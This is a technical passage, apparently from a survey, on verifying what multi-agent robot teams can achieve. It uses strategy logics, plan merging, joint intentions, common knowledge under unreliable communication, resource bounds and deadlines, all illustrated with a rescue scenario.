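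Their groups can use three sorts of action. Some can be performed only by the group as a whole, such as two people moving a couch through a narrow doorway. Others are performed by one member or a smaller group, as when one mathematician proves a lemma and another uses it to prove the theorem. The rest are combinations of independent actions, as when two doctors each treat one of a patient's two problems. In a version of the doctors' example, the right treatment for each problem depends on whether the patient has the other one, and each doctor is sure about only one problem. Together they know the whole diagnosis, so they know how to cure both.

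Under one of Liu and Wang's axioms, if a group knows how to reach a state where it will know how to achieve p, it already knows how to achieve p. A verifier can therefore check a long mission in stages. In a rescue, for example, it can show that the team knows how to free the person and will then know how to get the person out.

The rule for combining the know-how of separate groups no longer holds. Suppose Scout can light a flare only now, and the flare burns for one step, while Carrier needs three steps to reach the window. Scout knows how to have a flare burning and Carrier knows how to be at the window, but together they don't know how to have both at once. Some actions, such as opening and closing the same door, also can't be combined.

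Liu and Wang assume that agents outside the group don't affect the result of its actions. To include something like the digger, the modeller has to list every outcome the digger could cause as a possible result of the group's own action.

### When members can't share what they know

For Scout and Carrier together, H *out* is true even in the model without a radio. Scout's information leaves only one state possible, and in that state one joint action gets Carrier out. But Carrier has to make the move, and it cannot find out what Scout sees. Liu and Wang's definition gives the same positive answer, and they leave communication between groups to future work. In both logics, a positive answer means the team could succeed if its members could share what they know.

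Three checks can test whether the team can achieve its goal with what its members know. The first treats the team as one agent that sees everything any member sees and has as much memory as the team could use. If this agent fails, no exchange of messages will help. The second uses separate agents that send no messages. If they succeed, the team doesn't need to communicate. If only the merged agent succeeds, the third check adds the actual radio and its limits to the model.

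A radio may carry too little information at a time. If one of four corridors is open, a single bit leaves Carrier with two to choose from. Scout can send a second bit, but it helps only if Carrier's state records the first. If the new bit overwrites the old one, Carrier again has two corridors to choose from.

A radio may also be too slow. If a message takes k steps to arrive and Carrier needs one more step to leave, the roof has to hold for at least k + 1 steps. The first check did not include this message delay because its merged agent could act at once.

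If messages can get lost, the choice of code affects safety. If Carrier waits until it hears a letter, a lost message delays it but never sends it the wrong way. The radio might still lose every message, so the team can guarantee reaching the exit only if Scout keeps sending and a fairness constraint rules out losing every message. Suppose instead that the robots save power by letting a beep mean A and silence mean B. If A is open and the beep gets lost, Carrier takes B and gets stuck.

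### What the check costs

When agents see everything, the backwards algorithm can choose the best joint action separately for each state. With limited information, an agent must make the same choice in all states that look the same to it, so a checker may have to compare whole strategies. A robot with five moves and twenty distinguishable situations has 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) memoryless uniform strategies.

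For a model that lists its states explicitly, checking ATL with uniform strategies and no memory is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program could solve with a subroutine that answers NP questions instantly. Here, the program calls the subroutine for each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in the formula, starting with the innermost, and the subroutine guesses a joint strategy and tests whether it works.

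With a compact description, the problem is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete, according to He and colleagues. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ is defined like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the subroutine answers NEXP questions, whose guessed solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to test. A compact description can stand for exponentially many states, so even writing down one strategy may take exponential space. Checking ATL* with the same kind of strategy is also Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete, although ATL* appears to be harder to check than ATL when the states are listed.

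This corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which classified the problem as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues find mistakes in both halves of the earlier proof. Huang, Chen and Su argued that the problem is at least as hard as NEXP by using a formula that looks one step ahead and requires only objective ability, but checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete. Their argument that the problem is no harder than NEXP relied on a computation that switches repeatedly between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which places the problem only in a class that may be larger than NEXP.

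Subjective ability can be harder to check than objective ability. Checking objective ability in one step involves only the moves in the current state, and limited information makes it no harder. Checking subjective ability is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete for compact descriptions, even in one step.

He and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.6-Sol helped with their proofs, so the correction should be checked independently. The correction makes little practical difference to someone choosing a tool, because problems complete for either class have no polynomial-time algorithm.

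### Agents that remember everything

These results apply to strategies without memory. With full information, memory makes no difference to which ATL goals a team can achieve, but with limited information the team may need memory to succeed. For example, if Carrier's state records Scout's letter for only one step and Carrier has to wait longer than that before leaving, Carrier needs to remember the letter.

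The most generous assumption is perfect recall, which lets an agent base each move on everything it has observed so far. Under this assumption the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues had announced this result, relying on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, but Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first published proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They showed that the problem is undecidable even with only three agents, a team of two, and a goal of the form ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G *ok*.

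Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. Dima and Ţiplea turn each machine into a game that agents 1 and 2 can keep going forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that decided what such teams can do would therefore decide whether Turing machines halt.

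In the game, agent 3 makes moves that the other two can't fully observe, so many histories of the same length are possible. Each history represents one cell of the tape or a gap between two cells. Agent 1 can't distinguish a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 can't distinguish the gap from the next cell.

Suppose the machine has to move one cell to the right. In the history for the current cell, agent 1 can keep *ok* true only by playing the action that stands for this move. It must then play the same action in the gap, which looks the same to it. This forces agent 2 to play the action there too, and also in the next cell, which it can't distinguish from the gap. The instruction moves along the tape without any messages because each agent has to act the same way in histories it can't tell apart.

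The strategies in the proof are easy to compute, so Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' limited information. Individual models may still be easy to decide. In the corridor model without a radio, checking Carrier's three options is enough to answer the question, with or without memory.

### Getting an answer anyway

A verifier can limit each robot's memory and include the memory's contents in the model's state. It then checks memoryless strategies on this larger model. Giving three robots four bits each multiplies the number of states by up to 2¹², or 4,096. A positive answer also holds for robots with more memory, but a negative answer rules out only strategies that fit in four bits. No formula can give, for every model, a number of bits that would be enough, because checking with that many bits would solve the undecidable problem.

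Another possibility is to restrict who sees what. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem becomes decidable again, even with perfect recall, when observations are hierarchical, meaning the agents can be ordered so that each one sees at least as much as the next. Scout and Carrier satisfy this condition if Scout sees everything Carrier sees. They no longer satisfy it if Carrier has a private sensor on its stretcher, unless Carrier sends the readings to Scout.

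Making all moves public can also help. If agents 1 and 2 could see every move in Dima and Ţiplea's game, they could tell the histories apart, and the instruction would no longer pass from cell to cell. A team can announce all its own moves on a shared channel, but the moves of outsiders such as the digger must also be visible. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) cites separate research on broadcasting systems and on systems with public actions.

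If an exact check remains too slow, upper and lower bounds may be enough to determine whether the team can achieve its goal. Jamroga and colleagues use the full-information check as the upper bound. A team that fails when every member sees everything also fails when they see less, so a negative result is conclusive. In the corridor without a radio, the result is positive, which doesn't show whether the robots can succeed with what they know.

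It is harder to find a lower bound, meaning a check that answers yes only when the team can achieve the goal. The obvious adaptation of the backwards algorithm does not provide one. It adds a state only if one joint strategy leads to the states already found from every state that some member considers possible. Jamroga and colleagues prove that this algorithm can answer yes when the team cannot achieve the goal and no when it can. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) reports that it was dramatically faster than the exact check, but that its answers showed no correlation with the exact ones.

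In the corridor with a radio, the algorithm can miss an ability the team really has. Suppose that A is open and Scout has sent "A". From the current state alone, Carrier can't rule out that B is open and Scout sent the wrong letter. No move is right in both cases, so the algorithm never adds this state and reports that the team can't succeed. It doesn't use the fact that Scout never sends the wrong letter under the agreed strategy. If the modeller allows Scout to send only the truth, the state with the wrong letter disappears and the algorithm gives the right answer.

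The algorithm can also return yes when the goal already holds but the agent can't tell. Requiring the agent to know that the goal holds makes a yes reliable for one agent, but not for a team. Jamroga and colleagues therefore redefine a step so that moving between states an agent can't distinguish counts as part of a single activity. A yes from their modified algorithm is always correct, but a no is inconclusive.

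*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) applies both bounds. If they agree, their answer is correct, and if they differ, the result is inconclusive. The bounds always agreed in that paper's experiments, but they don't for every model. In the corridor without a radio, the upper bound is true and any valid lower bound is false, so the verifier has to check Carrier's uniform strategies to find that none works.

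## Exchanging plans and checking that they fit together

A team can have the capabilities and knowledge to reach its goal and still fail because its members' plans clash. The checks so far test whether a suitable plan or strategy exists. But robots often plan for themselves and then tell one another the result, so someone also has to check the plans they have made. The information the agents send limits what this check can establish.

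| What an agent sends | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|
| its full plan | whether the sender can perform every step, including private ones |
| its public steps, in order | whether the steps that affect other agents fit together, if the sender can manage the private steps in between |
| commitments, each a public step with a time | the same, for one particular order of steps across the team |
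| a goal in temporal logic | whether some joint behaviour satisfies everyone's goals |
| its controller, as an automaton | whether the sender's intended behaviour is compatible with the receiver's |

The names of the steps aren't enough. Each step has to come with its conditions and the changes it makes.

### Merging the announced plans

To merge several plans, a checker treats the start as a step that supplies the initial facts, and the goal as a final step that needs the goal facts. It then works through the conditions:

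1. List what every step needs.
2. For each condition, find an earlier step that adds it. This step is the supplier.
3. Look for threats, which are steps that remove the condition and could happen between the supplier and the step that needs it.
4. Try to move each threatening step before the supplier or after the step that needs the condition.
5. If neither is possible, choose another supplier or add a new step, and check the new step in the same way.

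The merged plan is sound once every condition has a supplier, no threats remain, and the ordering has no loops. A loop would require a step to come before itself.

Suppose that Scout announces *search*, Lifter announces *lift* and Carrier announces *carry*. Each plan looks reasonable to the robot that made it. Carrier assumes that someone will free the person, and it can see that the corridor is passable.

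| Step | Needs | Supplier | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift | found | search | none |
| carry | clear | lift | none |
| carry | corridor | start | lift |
| goal | out | carry | none |

Lifting removes *corridor* after the start has supplied it and before Carrier uses it. Lifter can't lift before the start, and it can't lift after the carry, because carrying needs *clear*, which only lifting adds. So no ordering of the three steps works. Adding *sweep* solves the problem, because Carrier then gets *corridor* from the sweep instead of the start. Sweeping needs *clear*, so it comes after the lift, and the lift is no longer a threat. The merged plan is search, lift, sweep, carry.

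The team already had the capabilities it needed, even though its announced plans were insufficient. When plans fail to merge, a robot may simply have left out a step, so the team doesn't necessarily need another member. Finding the missing step requires the full list of capabilities. If Carrier had announced its plan but not its ability to sweep, the other robots couldn't have suggested the repair.

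Sometimes agents can resolve a conflict just by reordering their steps. Suppose Scout also plans to leave through the corridor once it has found the person. Lifting threatens this step too, but Scout can leave before the lift or wait until after the sweep.

For a single fixed order, the checker could simulate the steps. Tracing suppliers and threats is more useful when the agents haven't fixed the order. Two agents with ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. If each step has two conditions, comparing every condition with every step takes only 800 comparisons. A plan without threats works in all the orders it allows. Finding a repair can take much longer, because each added step may create new threats.

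Brafman and Domshlak use the same test on commitments, which they write as pairs (a, t) of a public action and a time. If an action at time t needs a fact p, some agent must supply p at an earlier time t′, and no agent may remove it at any time t″ with t′ ≤ t″ ≤ t. The times give only the order of actions. The interval includes t, so an agent can't remove a fact at the moment another agent uses it. Read literally, the rule also forbids an action from removing a fact it needs. Loading a package onto a truck does this, because the package must be at the depot beforehand and isn't there afterwards. The paper's explanation mentions only other agents taking the package, so an implementation should exempt the action itself.

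### Keeping private steps private

Owners of different agents may not want to reveal everything their agents do. Brafman and Domshlak separated private from public actions to make planning faster, but the separation also lets agents keep some steps private. Each agent announces its public commitments in order and works out alone whether it can carry them out, adding any private actions it needs in between. Because these added actions are private, they can't interfere with other agents' plans. The agent has to tell the others only whether it can keep its commitments. Brafman and Domshlak point out that agents could therefore solve the problem with existing distributed algorithms, without a central planner.

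An agent that hides its steps can still reveal information about them through the commitments it accepts or refuses. Suppose Carrier's battery allows between zero and seven trips, and Carrier wants to keep the number secret. Another agent can ask whether Carrier could commit to four trips. If the answer is yes, it asks about six, and otherwise about two. A third question determines the exact number, since three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight possibilities. A planner that tries many combinations of commitments may ask such questions as part of its ordinary search, even if it wasn't designed to uncover private information.

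The final plan can also reveal information. If Carrier commits to clock times rather than just the order of steps, a long gap between two public steps suggests a long drive or a slow recharge. Carrier could answer cautiously, for example by never committing to more than three trips, but then the check might reject a plan that Carrier could have carried out.

Whether a fact can stay private depends on who else uses it. If Lifter's owner treats the rubble as confidential, the other robots can't find the threat to *corridor*, and the merger accepts a plan that fails.

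### Exchanging goals when robots meet

Robots may receive separate goals without making a joint plan. In *Decentralized multi-agent control from local LTL specifications* (Filippidis, Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos, 2012), each robot gets its own LTL goal and builds its own controller, and the goals may be incompatible. Because communication is limited, the robots exchange controllers when they meet and use model checking to test whether all the goals can be satisfied. Luckcuck and colleagues write in their survey that the robots exchange LTL specifications, but in the original paper they exchange automata.

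The two kinds of exchange can give different results. Suppose that Scout needs a fire door to be open again and again so that its radio signal gets out, while Lifter needs it closed again and again to keep smoke back. The goals

GF open and GF ¬open

are compatible, because the robots can take turns. But Scout's controller might wedge the door open for good, which satisfies Scout's goal and makes Lifter's impossible. A check of the goals would pass and a check of the controllers would fail. If Scout instead needed the door to stay open from some moment on, and Lifter needed it to stay closed from some moment on, no controllers could satisfy both.

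A program checks the goals by combining the robots' models with automata that represent those goals. It then looks for a reachable loop that the robots can repeat forever while satisfying every goal. A robot with 50 positions and a ten-state automaton has 500 combined states. Two such robots together have 250,000, and three have 125 million. Filippidis and colleagues reduce the work by having robots interact only when they share facts, such as the state of the same door. Robots that share no facts can still collide, so a separate motion controller prevents this.

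Robots that check their goals only in pairs when they meet can also miss conflicts among three or more robots. Suppose three robots must each end up parked in a bay, and there are only two bays, with room for one robot each. Any two of the goals are compatible, but all three together aren't. A robot that has passed the check with one partner should therefore include that partner's goal when it meets the next. The robots should also treat a goal as unchecked until they have met its owner.

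*A Receding Horizon Approach to Multi-Agent Planning from Local LTL Specifications* (Tůmová and Dimarogonas, 2014) allows an agent's LTL goal to place requirements on what other agents do. Carrier's goal could then require Lifter to free the person before Carrier arrives. Planning for the whole team at once takes a lot of computation, so the agents plan a short way ahead, act, and plan again. Under certain assumptions, they provably satisfy all their goals eventually. Some assumption is unavoidable because an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may enter a state from which it can't complete the rest of its goal.

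*Multi-Agent Planning under Local LTL Specifications and Event-Based Synchronization* (2016) first divides the agents into dependency classes. If one agent's goal depends on another agent, both belong to the same class, and classes that share an agent are merged. Carrier depends on Lifter and Lifter on Scout, so all three have to plan together, while two robots guarding the gate can form a class of their own. The paper lets the members of a class synchronise and replan when particular events occur, instead of using the simplest method, which is to wait for one another after every step. This way, a slow robot doesn't hold up the others each time.

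If the agents' goals are incompatible, at least one of them has to change. *Reconfiguration in Motion Planning of Single- and Multi-agent Systems* (Guo and Dimarogonas, 2013) describes a method for finding a plan that satisfies an impossible goal as far as it can, balancing the effort the plan requires against its distance from the original goal. With several agents, the method also uses their dependencies and relative priorities. The plan is then checked against a different goal, so whoever set the original one should see the change before the robots act on it.

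### Settling on one of several joint plans

In the corridor game, a team with two sound joint plans can fail if its members follow different ones. Scout can hold either corridor and Carrier can take either, but success is certain only in the two of the four combinations where both robots use the same corridor. If each robot picks at random, they match half the time with two corridors and one time in ten with ten corridors.

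Each matching pair of moves passes every check so far, and neither robot has a reason to prefer one pair over another. Exchanging proposals may not help. If Scout proposes A while Carrier proposes B, and each accepts the other's proposal, Scout holds B and Carrier takes A, so their moves still don't match. The robots need a tie-breaking rule set before the mission, such as "Scout's proposal wins".

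They could also agree to always use the first passable corridor in alphabetical order, which needs no message if both can see which corridors are passable. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) compares information built into computers before they join a system to the meaning of a red traffic light, which licensed drivers share because they are licensed. This suggests loading the same rule into every robot and checking that none has an older version. But if A has collapsed and only Scout knows, the rule makes Scout hold B while Carrier takes A.

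A verifier can test such a rule by including it in the model and fixing each robot's choices to the ones it dictates. The verifier then checks whether the rule picks matching parts of a winning joint strategy in every situation the robots may face, rather than whether such a strategy exists.

### What a shared plan adds to a correct one

A merged plan shows that the steps fit together if everyone performs them. It doesn't require anyone to help when a step goes wrong, or to avoid getting in the way. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe what else a group needs in their theory of SharedPlans. The members must

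- mutually believe in a recipe, a set of smaller actions that together amount to the group's action
- each intend that the group perform the action
- each intend that the others succeed in their parts
- have individual or shared plans for the parts.

Mutual belief works like common knowledge, except that the belief may be false.

Grosz and Kraus's main example is a dinner that Kate and Dan prepare together. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Both must know the details of the dessert, but neither needs to know the other's full recipe for the dish they make alone. They can't both use one pan at the same time, so if they detect a possible conflict, they have to talk about it.

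The plan can be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe. Someone who has bought a bicycle in a box may know only that the instructions are inside. A group can also leave a part unassigned, as long as its members believe that some person or subgroup can do it. In the rescue, the team could set off before deciding who will clear the corridor. A verifier can use the earlier capability checks to determine whether such a belief is justified. If no robot can sweep, for example, the belief is false.

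If Carrier intends that its teammates succeed, it shouldn't park where Lifter needs to stand, even if no step in Carrier's own plan depends on that spot. If Lifter's lamp fails, Carrier has a reason to light the rubble. An earlier version of the theory, by Grosz and Sidner, lacked an adequate account of the intention that others succeed and broke every joint activity directly into actions by single agents. Grosz and Kraus allow shared plans inside shared plans, so two robots can jointly lift a beam as one part of a larger rescue.

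The theory is hard to use as a test. Grosz and Kraus intend their formulas as a specification for designing agents, not as direct input to a theorem prover. A robot's program may have no variable called "intention", so a verifier has to decide which parts of the program count as an intention. It is easier to check the behaviour that the intention should produce, such as Carrier staying out of Lifter's way.

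### What joint intentions require

Plans also need a rule for what happens when a member discovers that the goal has already been achieved or become impossible. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following the rules of the road, but they are not a team.

In the convoy described by Levesque and colleagues, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose that each intends to do this as long as the other does, and that both know it. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The arrangement can also fail without such a discovery. B may pull over because of car trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the way. Levesque and colleagues use the example to argue against accounts that build teamwork from individual intentions and mutual beliefs,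 including Grosz and Sidner's early theory.

A team's shared goal can end before the team has agreed to end it. If the team is treated as a single agent that keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, a member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible will drop it while the others don't yet know.

Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each member. Towards a goal p, a member must always be in one of three positions:

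- It doesn't believe that p holds, and it wants p to hold eventually.
- It believes that p holds, and it wants everyone to believe this mutually.
- It believes that p can never hold, and it wants everyone to believe this mutually.

A joint persistent goal begins with the members mutually believing that p is false and that they all want p to be true. They continue to mutually believe that each member is in one of the three positions until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for pursuing p no longer holds. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to perform an action together while mutually believing throughout that they are performing it.

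It follows that each member also has an individual commitment to p. If a member discovers that p is impossible, a commitment to tell the others replaces it. Suppose that Lifter's arm breaks. With only a merged plan, Carrier could wait for *clear* for ever. Under a joint intention, Lifter has to report the fault. A verifier can check a simple version of this duty with the formula

G(Lifter believes *broken* → F Carrier believes *broken*)

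where *broken* means that Lifter's arm can no longer lift. This requires less than mutual belief, but it is enough to stop Carrier from waiting.

Under the theory, members must persist even when they suspect that a partner has given up, which can waste effort. Levesque and colleagues reply that each member can rely on the other to report that the goal is hopeless, and that the group would break up if members left at the first doubt. The reply is convincing only if the reports arrive. Their definition assumes that the members can always reach the right mutual belief, and they leave aside the case where communication is impossible.

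Grosz and Kraus argue that SharedPlans are more general. They also count agreeing on a recipe and dividing up its parts as part of the plan, which matters when a team starts without knowing how it will do the job. Still, the convoy example shows why a verifier should check separately for a duty to report, whichever theory the designers prefer.

Others think intentions are the wrong starting point. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes accounts by Tuomela, Gilbert and Castelfranchi in which agreements or commitments create obligations between the members. This view has an advantage for robots from different manufacturers, because an outsider can't easily inspect their intentions but can compare a written obligation, such as "report a broken arm within ten seconds", with the messages a robot sent.

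### When messages may not arrive

Mutual belief and common knowledge are hard to create by radio. Suppose Scout sends "use A". When the message arrives, Carrier knows the plan. When Carrier's reply arrives, Scout knows that Carrier knows, and when Scout's reply to that arrives, Carrier knows that Scout knows that Carrier knows. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

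The two generals need every level of knowledge because neither may ever attack alone. In Halpern and Moses's proof, each general follows a fixed protocol, so his actions depend only on what he has seen and on his clock. If one general attacks in some situation, he also attacks in every situation that looks the same to him. A correct protocol ensures that the other general attacks in all those situations too, so the first general knows that both are attacking. The same holds for the other general, so whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking. Repeating the argument gives every further level.

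They also prove that unreliable messages can't create common knowledge. If any number of messages may get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. The generals stay in camp if no messages get through, so the rule they wanted in the previous section can't exist.

Unpredictable delays can also prevent common knowledge, even if no message is lost. When a fact becomes common knowledge, every member's information has to change at the same moment. In the previous section, a reliable radio created common knowledge because every letter arrived exactly one step after Scout sent it. If delivery is certain but may take any length of time, Scout can't tell when Carrier has the letter. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the result for such delays: it can never be common knowledge that a message has been delivered.

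Most joint plans don't need such strong agreement. In the corridor game, Scout can hold A first and then send a message, and Carrier can wait until it arrives. Carrier only has to know that Scout is holding A and will keep holding it. A lost message only delays Carrier. Before requiring a stronger agreement, the verifier should check whether the robot that runs no risk can act first, since this is often possible.

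Halpern and Moses also describe two weaker forms of common knowledge, one for cases where everyone must act eventually and one for cases where everyone must act within a set time of each other. The first is enough if two robots must each switch off a gas valve, in either order. The second would suit robots that must close two fire doors within a minute of each other. Both forms require messages that are certain to arrive, and the second also requires a limit on how long they take.

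Robots can use a shared clock to coordinate when their messages are unreliable. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone has access to the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Robots that agree before the mission to lift a beam at five can therefore lift it together without a message. They can't safely cancel the lift over an unreliable radio, because one robot might receive the cancellation and another might not. If every message is sure to arrive within three seconds, a message stamped with its sending time becomes common knowledge three seconds after it is sent, provided that all the robots know the limit and their clocks agree. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the robots may act a tenth of a second apart.

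A designer can also accept a small risk. Suppose the radio loses one message in ten and the losses are independent. Lifter commits to lifting at five and sends Carrier five copies of the message. The chance that all are lost, leaving Lifter to lift alone, is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if a steel door blocks the signal while Lifter is sending, all five copies are lost together, so the verifier needs evidence that the losses are independent.

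Agents can also use clocks to avoid relying on the assumption in the theory of joint intentions. Levesque and colleagues allow a commitment to end at an expiry date. If Lifter's arm and radio both fail, it cannot tell Carrier that the lift is impossible. But if both robots have agreed to abandon the plan at half past five unless *clear* holds by then, and both can see whether the person is free, the commitment ends for both at the same moment.

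## Adding time, limited resources and unreliable actions

The next table extends the rescue table to show how long each action takes, how much battery charge it uses and how often it works.

| Action | Minutes | Units of charge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 7 | 2 | 0.95 |
| lift | 6 | 5 | 0.90 |
| sweep | 6 | 3 | 0.98 |
| carry | 3 | 4 | 0.90 |

The four-step plan still passes the earlier checks, but it takes 22 minutes, which is too long if the roof will hold for only 20. Suppose also that Scout starts with 4 units of charge, Lifter with 6 and Carrier with 5. Sweeping and carrying together use 7 units, so Carrier stops in the corridor with the person on board. Even with more time and charge, the plan would still fail about one time in four, because all four actions have to work.

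### Actions with costs

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, describe RB±ATL, a version of ATL in which every action uses or produces some amount of each resource. Every agent can always do nothing, which is free. The formula

⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩F p

means that team A can ensure p with budget b, whatever the others do. At every step of every run, the amount the team has used so far, minus the amount it has produced, must stay within b. The team can therefore recharge first and spend afterwards, but it can't overspend now and recharge later.

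In one of their examples, the two resources can be read as energy and money. Agent 1 can buy two units of energy for one coin, and it needs five units for the action that reaches the goal. Alone, it needs a budget of three units and one coin. Agent 2 can sell one unit of energy for one coin. Each time the team buys and then sells, it gains one unit of energy and has the same money as before, so together the agents need only the coin. They buy four times, selling once between purchases, and end up with exactly five units. The agents need memory to do this, because they return to the same state several times and have to act differently on the last visit.

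The checker must detect loops, or its search might never end. If the search returns to an earlier state with more of one resource and no less of the others, the team could repeat the loop indefinitely, so Alechina and colleagues treat that resource as unlimited from then on. If a loop gains nothing, the search abandons it.

Real batteries have limited capacity, however. If the agents' battery held only four units, they would never reach five, and the check would wrongly pass them. For robots, it is better to give each battery a capacity and record its level in the state.

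### Pooled and separate batteries

RB±ATL adds up the resources that all the team members use and compares the total with a single budget. The rescue plan uses 14 units and the robots have 15 between them, so the check passes even though Carrier can't finish. *The virtues of idleness* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2017) compares this with two other ways of accounting for resources. The members can agree in advance how much each will contribute and receive, or each agent can use only its own resources, in which case the rescue fails.

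If the robots can share charge, the model needs actions for the transfer. Scout has 2 units left after the search. Its action "give" uses them and adds the fact *charge waiting*. Carrier's action "receive" needs that fact, removes it and adds 2 units to Carrier's battery. Carrier now has exactly the 7 units it needs, so the goal is reachable. The fact prevents Carrier from receiving charge that nobody has given. If the cable loses half the charge, Carrier gets only 1 unit from Scout and at most half a unit from Lifter, so the plan fails again, although the pooled check would still show one unit to spare.

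Agents outside the team may draw on the same resources. *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (Bulling and Nguyen, 2015) gives the example of a department with $4,000 for conference travel. Three lecturers need $500 each, but the dean and two professors may claim $1,000 each first, leaving too little for all three lecturers. If the professors join the lecturers' team, the lecturers can all go, because even the dean's most expensive trip, at $2,000, leaves enough money. Letting opponents claim first is a cautious rule, and it suits a charging station that the digger's crew also uses.

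Budgets also complicate checking a mission in stages. In an example from *The virtues of idleness*, a robot has to reach a place from which it can report to base forever. Each move uses 2 units of energy, and the environment can force the robot to move twice. After arriving, it needs 1 unit to send its first report, and then it alternates between recharging and reporting. A robot that starts with 4 units can reach the place, but it may have no energy left to send the first report. Checking each stage with its own budget would wrongly approve the robot with 4 units, although it needs 5. The second stage has to be checked with only the energy left over from the first.

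A checker must also count a run that stops for lack of charge as a failure. The formal definition in *The virtues of idleness* covers only endless runs in which the agents have enough resources for every action. Read literally, it accepts a strategy that requires Carrier to use charge it doesn't have, because that strategy has no such runs and so none that miss the goal. The paper's explanation does say that the agents must be able to carry out the strategy, and the definition of RB±ATL includes this requirement.

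### Which choices make checking undecidable

*State of the Art in Logics for Verification of Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina and Logan) surveys which of these logics a program can check. The table combines its results with those of Bulling and Nguyen.

| What the model allows | Can a checker always give an answer? |
|---|---|
| actions only use up resources | yes, and with one resource it is no harder than for ATL |
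| agents produce resources up to a fixed limit | yes |
| agents produce resources without limit, and only the team has a budget (RB±ATL) | yes, but the time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of resources |
| the same, but outsiders have their own budgets too | no |
| everyone shares one pool, without limit | yes for one resource, no for two or more |

Limiting the opponents' resources makes the check harder. The proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that can do everything a Turing machine can. One agent simulates the machine, with the amounts of two resources representing the counters. It produces a unit to add one and uses a unit to subtract one. Testing whether a counter is zero is difficult because an agent can prove that it has a unit by using it, but no action proves that it has none. The opponent therefore keeps an identical stock and can win by using one of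 its own units if the first agent falsely claims that a counter is zero. If the claim is true, the opponent has no unit to use and can't make that move. An opponent with unlimited resources could always make it, so the construction would no longer work.

In the logic of *The virtues of idleness*, removing the free "do nothing" action makes even the version with fresh budgets and unlimited opponents undecidable. This result depends on fine details of the definitions, since Alechina and Logan list a more expressive relative of RB±ATL that remains decidable without such an action.

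Undecidability isn't the main obstacle for the rescue team, because its batteries have limited capacity and its mission has a time limit. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler algorithms for models in which every action, including waiting, uses up some of one resource, such as time. The search ends when that resource runs out.

### Deadlines and steps

In the simplest timed model, time passes in equal steps and each action takes a whole number of them. The backwards algorithm for ATL then handles deadlines with little change, because its rounds already count the steps to the goal. The state must also record how many steps each unfinished action still needs. The robots must all be ready in the same step to begin a joint action. If Lifter is three minutes from the beam and Carrier is five, the lift can't start before minute five, and the model must let Lifter wait.

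In Capability Temporal Logic, as Leahy and colleagues define it, the time window limits when a task starts, so it is easy to write a deadline incorrectly. With one-minute steps, a five-minute task inside F[0,20) may start at minute 19 and end at minute 24. If the task has to be over by minute 20, the window should be [0,16).

The length of a step can change the answer. With five-minute steps and rounding to the nearest step, each of the four rescue actions takes one step, so the plan appears to meet a 20-minute deadline when it actually takes 22 minutes. Rounding up gives seven steps, or 35 minutes, which makes the plan appear to miss even a 25-minute deadline that the robots could meet.

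For the team's own actions, it is safer to round durations up, provided that a robot that finishes early can wait. The time that something the team needs will last, such as the roof, should be rounded down. The time the digger takes to tip its rubble should also be rounded down, because overestimating it can make an unsafe plan look safe.

The states also don't show what happens between steps. If Scout is in the stairwell and Carrier is in the cellar, and they have swapped places by the next step, neither state shows a collision, even though the robots would have met halfway in a narrow passage. Leahy and colleagues record when an agent is travelling between two places, but a task counts only agents that are at a place, so the modeller has to add a separate rule for the passage.

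Shorter steps reduce these errors but enlarge the model. The four facts of the rescue give 16 combinations. If Scout's battery has levels from 0 to 4, Lifter's from 0 to 6 and Carrier's from 0 to 7, there are 4,480 combinations. Adding a clock that counts minutes from 0 to 25 raises this to 116,480, and counting the same period in seconds raises it to more than 6.7 million. Timed automata avoid rounding by using clocks that can take any real value. Their checkers group clock readings that allow the same things to happen next. This keeps the number of cases finite, though that number grows quickly as clocks are added.

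### The highest probability the team can ensure

ATL ignores how likely chance events are, so probabilistic ATL (PATL) adds a probability threshold to the formula. As Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, define it,

⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≥0.8) F p

means that team A has a strategy that makes the probability of reaching p at least 0.8, whatever the others do. The model gives a probability for each possible result of a joint action instead of a single next state.

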